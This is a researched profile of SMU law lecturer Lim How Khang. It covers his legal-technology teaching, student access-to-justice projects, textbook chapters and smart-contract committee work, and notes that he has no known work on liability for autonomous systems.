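Lim teaches four courses at SMU: Criminal Law, Ethics and Social Responsibility, and two on technology and law, Digital Intelligence for Lawyers and Digital Innovation for Access to Justice. His 2022 CV and current SMU profile list the same courses. Criminal law was his field as a prosecutor. Neither source lists courses in contract or tort, the areas of law that mostly determine who pays when a machine causes a loss.

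### Digital Innovation for Access to Justice

In *Digital Innovation for Access to Justice*, a course at SMU, students build software for people with a legal problem and little means of getting help. Each group works with a legal aid organisation or public agency in Singapore. Under Lim's outline for 2023/24, the course begins with three seminars on what counts as a legal need, how Singapore regulates lawyers and what that means for automated services, and the risks of technology, such as breaches of privacy. Four workshops then teach whatever the projects require, such as chatbots, machine learning or document assembly, in which a program drafts a legal document from the user's answers. Students spend the rest of the term testing and improving their software.

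The group project and its presentation make up 60% of the mark, an individual essay 30% and class participation 10%. There is no exam. Students don't have to know how to program, but Lim advised them to have some relevant background. By 2023/24, experience of using ChatGPT was enough.

Two projects from early 2021 illustrate what a group could do in one term. Both had SMU's Pro Bono Centre and the judiciary's Office of Transformation and Innovation as partners.

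Probate Helpers was for people handling a dead relative's will. They usually need a court order, called a grant of probate, before they can distribute the assets. According to SMU's *Improving Access to Justice for the Average Singaporean*, applicants had to fill in several forms and go to a filing bureau more than once. Over 13 weeks, the students designed an online questionnaire in everyday language that led applicants through the process, and tested it with users (SMU, 2021). Teo Sijing, the law student who led the team, said it was "alarming" to be reminded constantly how inaccessible legal language and processes were.

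The other project, the Virtual Legal Clinic, would let volunteer lawyers give advice online at scheduled times. The students looked at how to confirm applicants' identities through Singpass, Singapore's national digital identity system, check their financial eligibility, and match them with a lawyer.

The Probate Helpers team entered the Iron Tech Lawyer Invitational, an international student competition that Georgetown University's law school holds in the United States. No Singapore university had taken part before. The team faced 16 others and shared second place. The judges considered whether each tool was easy to use, could grow and met the client's needs.

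SMU tied for second again in 2022, according to the course outline. Georgetown Law's *Iron Tech Lawyer Invitational* lists two second-place entries that year. One was a legal guide for homeless young people in Denver, so SMU's must have been the other, a web app called Afterlife. It too helped with probate, as well as with letters of administration, which relatives need when there is no will. It also drafted documents automatically and linked to funeral services.

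These prizes are good evidence that the students made usable prototypes, but not that the tools improved access to justice. SMU gave no figures for errors avoided or time saved, and did not report that the courts had adopted either of the 2021 projects. Its project page has a section headed "Feedback from Partner", but the praise there comes from Lim, who credited the students with "deep empathy for the layperson end-user".

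### The legal needs survey

In 2021 Lim won a grant from the Singapore Judicial College, the judiciary's training body, as principal investigator of a pilot survey of legal needs and access to justice. Such a survey asks people what legal problems they have had and what they did about them. It can reach people who never saw a lawyer or went to court, and so don't appear in court records. Lim's students use a standard guide to the method, the OECD's *Legal Needs Surveys and Access to Justice*, which draws on 25 years of national surveys.

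The survey results could have helped the course by showing which problems most needed a tool. In *Lim How Khang*, a 2021 SMU page about his project teaching, Lim said he would publish them in a paper after completing the survey. No results have been found, and it is unclear whether he finished the survey.

Asked on the same page about his vision for the field, he quoted Chief Justice Menon, who had told newly qualified lawyers to see technology "not as a competitor, but as a partner". The student projects reflect a similar idea, with software that guides an applicant through a procedure or helps people reach a volunteer lawyer.

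### Two textbook chapters

Lim also helped write two chapters of *Law and Technology in Singapore*, a textbook for readers who know the law but not the technology, and he and his co-authors contributed to both editions. The first edition (Chesterman, Goh and Phang, 2021) offered students, practising lawyers and interested laypeople an overview of the relevant technologies and their effect on the law. The second edition (Chesterman, Goh and Phang, 2025) aimed to add newer technologies, including AI, and to say more about Southeast Asia.

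Chapter 2 introduces the technologies. Seng, Lim and Soh wrote the first version, *An Introduction to the Relevant Technologies* (2021), and Seng, Soh and Lim (2025) wrote the version in the second edition. In *Book Review* (2026), Jon Truby of the National University of Singapore says the new version explains algorithms, machine learning, digital signatures and blockchains (transaction records shared across many computers), and describes the development from rule-based systems to today's large language models.

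Lim has worked with both kinds of system, since L4 is rule-based and the 2019 study of court judgments used early language models. Truby singled out the chapter's account of attention and of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict words in general text. He found it concise but "sufficient for lawyers to grasp why these systems are powerful and fallible". Because a language model has learned to predict likely text, it can draft a convincing paragraph of legal argument and just as easily produce a convincing reference to a case that doesn't exist.

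Much of the material on generative AI is probably new, since the first edition came out in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Truby wrote that the editors had commissioned new work on the subject. The chapters before the one on tort, which include both of Lim How Khang's, take up 88 more pages than in the first edition. The tort chapter began on page 269 in Amirthalingam, Chan and Lim's *Tort law* (2021) and on page 357 in Amirthalingam, Chan and Lim's *Tort law* (2025). Some of the growth must come from the regulation of technology, which had one chapter in the contents that Singapore Academy of Law (2021) published for the first edition and now has two.

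Chapter 8, "The Practice of Law", is by Soh, Rajesh Sreenivasan, Dorcas Quek Anderson, Eunice Chua and Lim. Sreenivasan heads the technology practice at the Singapore law firm Rajah & Tann, which described the 2021 version as a study of how technology had affected legal practice and of the future role of legal engineering, process automation and digitalisation. Truby wrote that the 2025 version surveys tools for disputes, transactions and the delivery of legal services, from e-discovery (searching electronic documents for evidence) to online mediation and arbitration. It treats generative AI mainly as a useful tool that professional rules and intellectual property law should constrain.

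The detailed warnings about generative AI seem to be in chapter 7, which Soh, Josh Lee Kok Thong and Gregory Vijayendran wrote without Lim. According to Truby, the dangers the chapter discusses include invented authorities, a bias towards foreign law and the leaking of confidential prompts.

Truby highly recommended the book and expected the chapters on legal practice to be the most immediately useful to the profession. He did not judge chapter 8 separately. His one reservation, which he did not direct at either of Lim's chapters, was that such a broad book lacks depth in places. Truby is not entirely independent, because he works at the university where Simon Chesterman, one of the editors, led the law faculty when the first edition appeared.

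Lim has also taught the basics to practising lawyers. *Electronic documents, signatures and evidence*, IPOS International's programme for a seminar on technology law, includes his recorded lecture "Digital Computing 101". Participants could also watch an introduction to technology law by Yeong Zee Kin, chief executive of the Singapore Academy of Law. IPOS International (2024) recommended the seminars to lawyers, in-house counsel and IT professionals.

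### Smart contracts and committee work

By February 2022 Lim sat on three committees outside SMU. He had joined the Academy's law reform subcommittee on smart contracts in 2019. In 2020 he joined an Infocomm Media Development Authority legal panel on the governance of blockchain consortia, and an Academy subcommittee on accrediting specialists in data and the digital economy.

The smart-contracts subcommittee is his closest documented link to private law. A smart contract is an agreement that software carries out at least in part, for example by releasing a payment when goods arrive. The Singapore Academy of Law said in its *SAL Law Reform Committee Bulletin* (2020) that it was studying how Singapore's contract law applies to such agreements and expected to finish in 2021. The study would complement one by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which was examining when a contract in code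 is binding, how courts should interpret it and what remedies are available if it fails to execute as the parties intended.

The Academy does not seem to have published the study. Singapore Academy of Law's *Research & Publications*, which lists its law reform papers up to 2026, has no report on contract law and smart contracts. The only paper on the list with smart contracts in its title is about derivatives. The Academy produced it with the derivatives trade association ISDA, the law firm Clifford Chance and the software company R3 (Singapore Academy of Law, 2020). It is unclear whether Lim's subcommittee contributed.

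That paper, ISDA's *Private International Law Aspects of Smart Derivatives Contracts Utilizing Distributed Ledger Technology* (2020), is about which country's law applies. Its main example is an interest rate swap, in which two parties exchange payments that depend on interest rates. On an agreed date, the software takes in the current rate and records the net amount one party owes the other. The parties may be in different countries and their shared record has no single location, so a court has to decide which law governs the contract and whether it can hear the dispute. The paper expressly leaves out tort.

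Lim also reviewed a student article by Louis Lau on smart contracts for the website LawTech.Asia. Lau asked whether a contract that exists only as code can satisfy section 6 of Singapore's Civil Law Act, which requires certain contracts to be in writing and signed. Singapore's courts had accepted emails as writing, and Lau thought the same reasoning might extend to code, but no court had decided the point. He considered a blockchain signature easier to defend, because the Electronic Transactions Act already recognises digital signatures that are unique to the signer and under the signer's sole control. He advised keeping a signed text in ordinary language alongside the code. Lim's role as reviewer doesn't show that he agreed with Lau's conclusions.

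### Liability for autonomous systems

Lim's research on contracts is about how to express them in code. His listed publications include nothing on contract or tort liability for harm that AI causes.

The textbook's chapter on tort is easy to misattribute to Lim How Khang because one of its authors, Hannah Yee-Fen Lim, has the same surname and also has degrees in computer science and law. She is an associate professor of business law at Nanyang Technological University and published a book on autonomous vehicles and the law in 2018. She wrote the chapter with Kumaralingam Amirthalingam and Gary Chan Kok Yew. According to Truby, it covers the standard of care for autonomous vehicles and the difficulty of applying the tests for negligence to opaque models. A claimant normally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the damage. If a car's software has learned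 its behaviour from data, even its makers may struggle to explain why the car failed to brake.

Lau Kwan Ho and Goh Yihan wrote the chapter on contract, which covers agreements that machine-learning programs negotiate. Five other authors wrote the one on criminal law, the subject Lim teaches. They consider, among other things, whether the law could ever hold an advanced AI system criminally liable.

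Chen Siyuan, Sampson Lim and Beverly Lim wrote the Academy's report on self-driving cars, *Attribution of civil liability for accidents involving automated cars* (Chen, Lim and Lim, 2020). Lim How Khang was not an author of this report either. It examined negligence, product liability and no-fault schemes, and found that each would be difficult to apply when an automated system rather than a person controls the car. It made no firm recommendation for changing the law. The report belonged to a series on robotics and AI for which the Academy had a separate subcommittee, and Lim How Khang's CV does not list him as a member.

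Singapore has not yet settled the matter by statute, but a bill is due in Parliament in 2027. Yeong (2026) said in *Law Reform in Practice* that the Academy responded in June to a public consultation on autonomous vehicles, after private discussions with lawyers who specialise in personal injury, insurance, data protection and cybersecurity.

The second seminar of Lim's access to justice course covers lawyers' professional standards and liability and their implications for automated legal services. The topic is practical for his students, because someone who relies on a probate app may lose time or money if the app is wrong. It is also the closest his teaching comes to the question of who should pay for harm from autonomous systems, on which he has made no known public statement.
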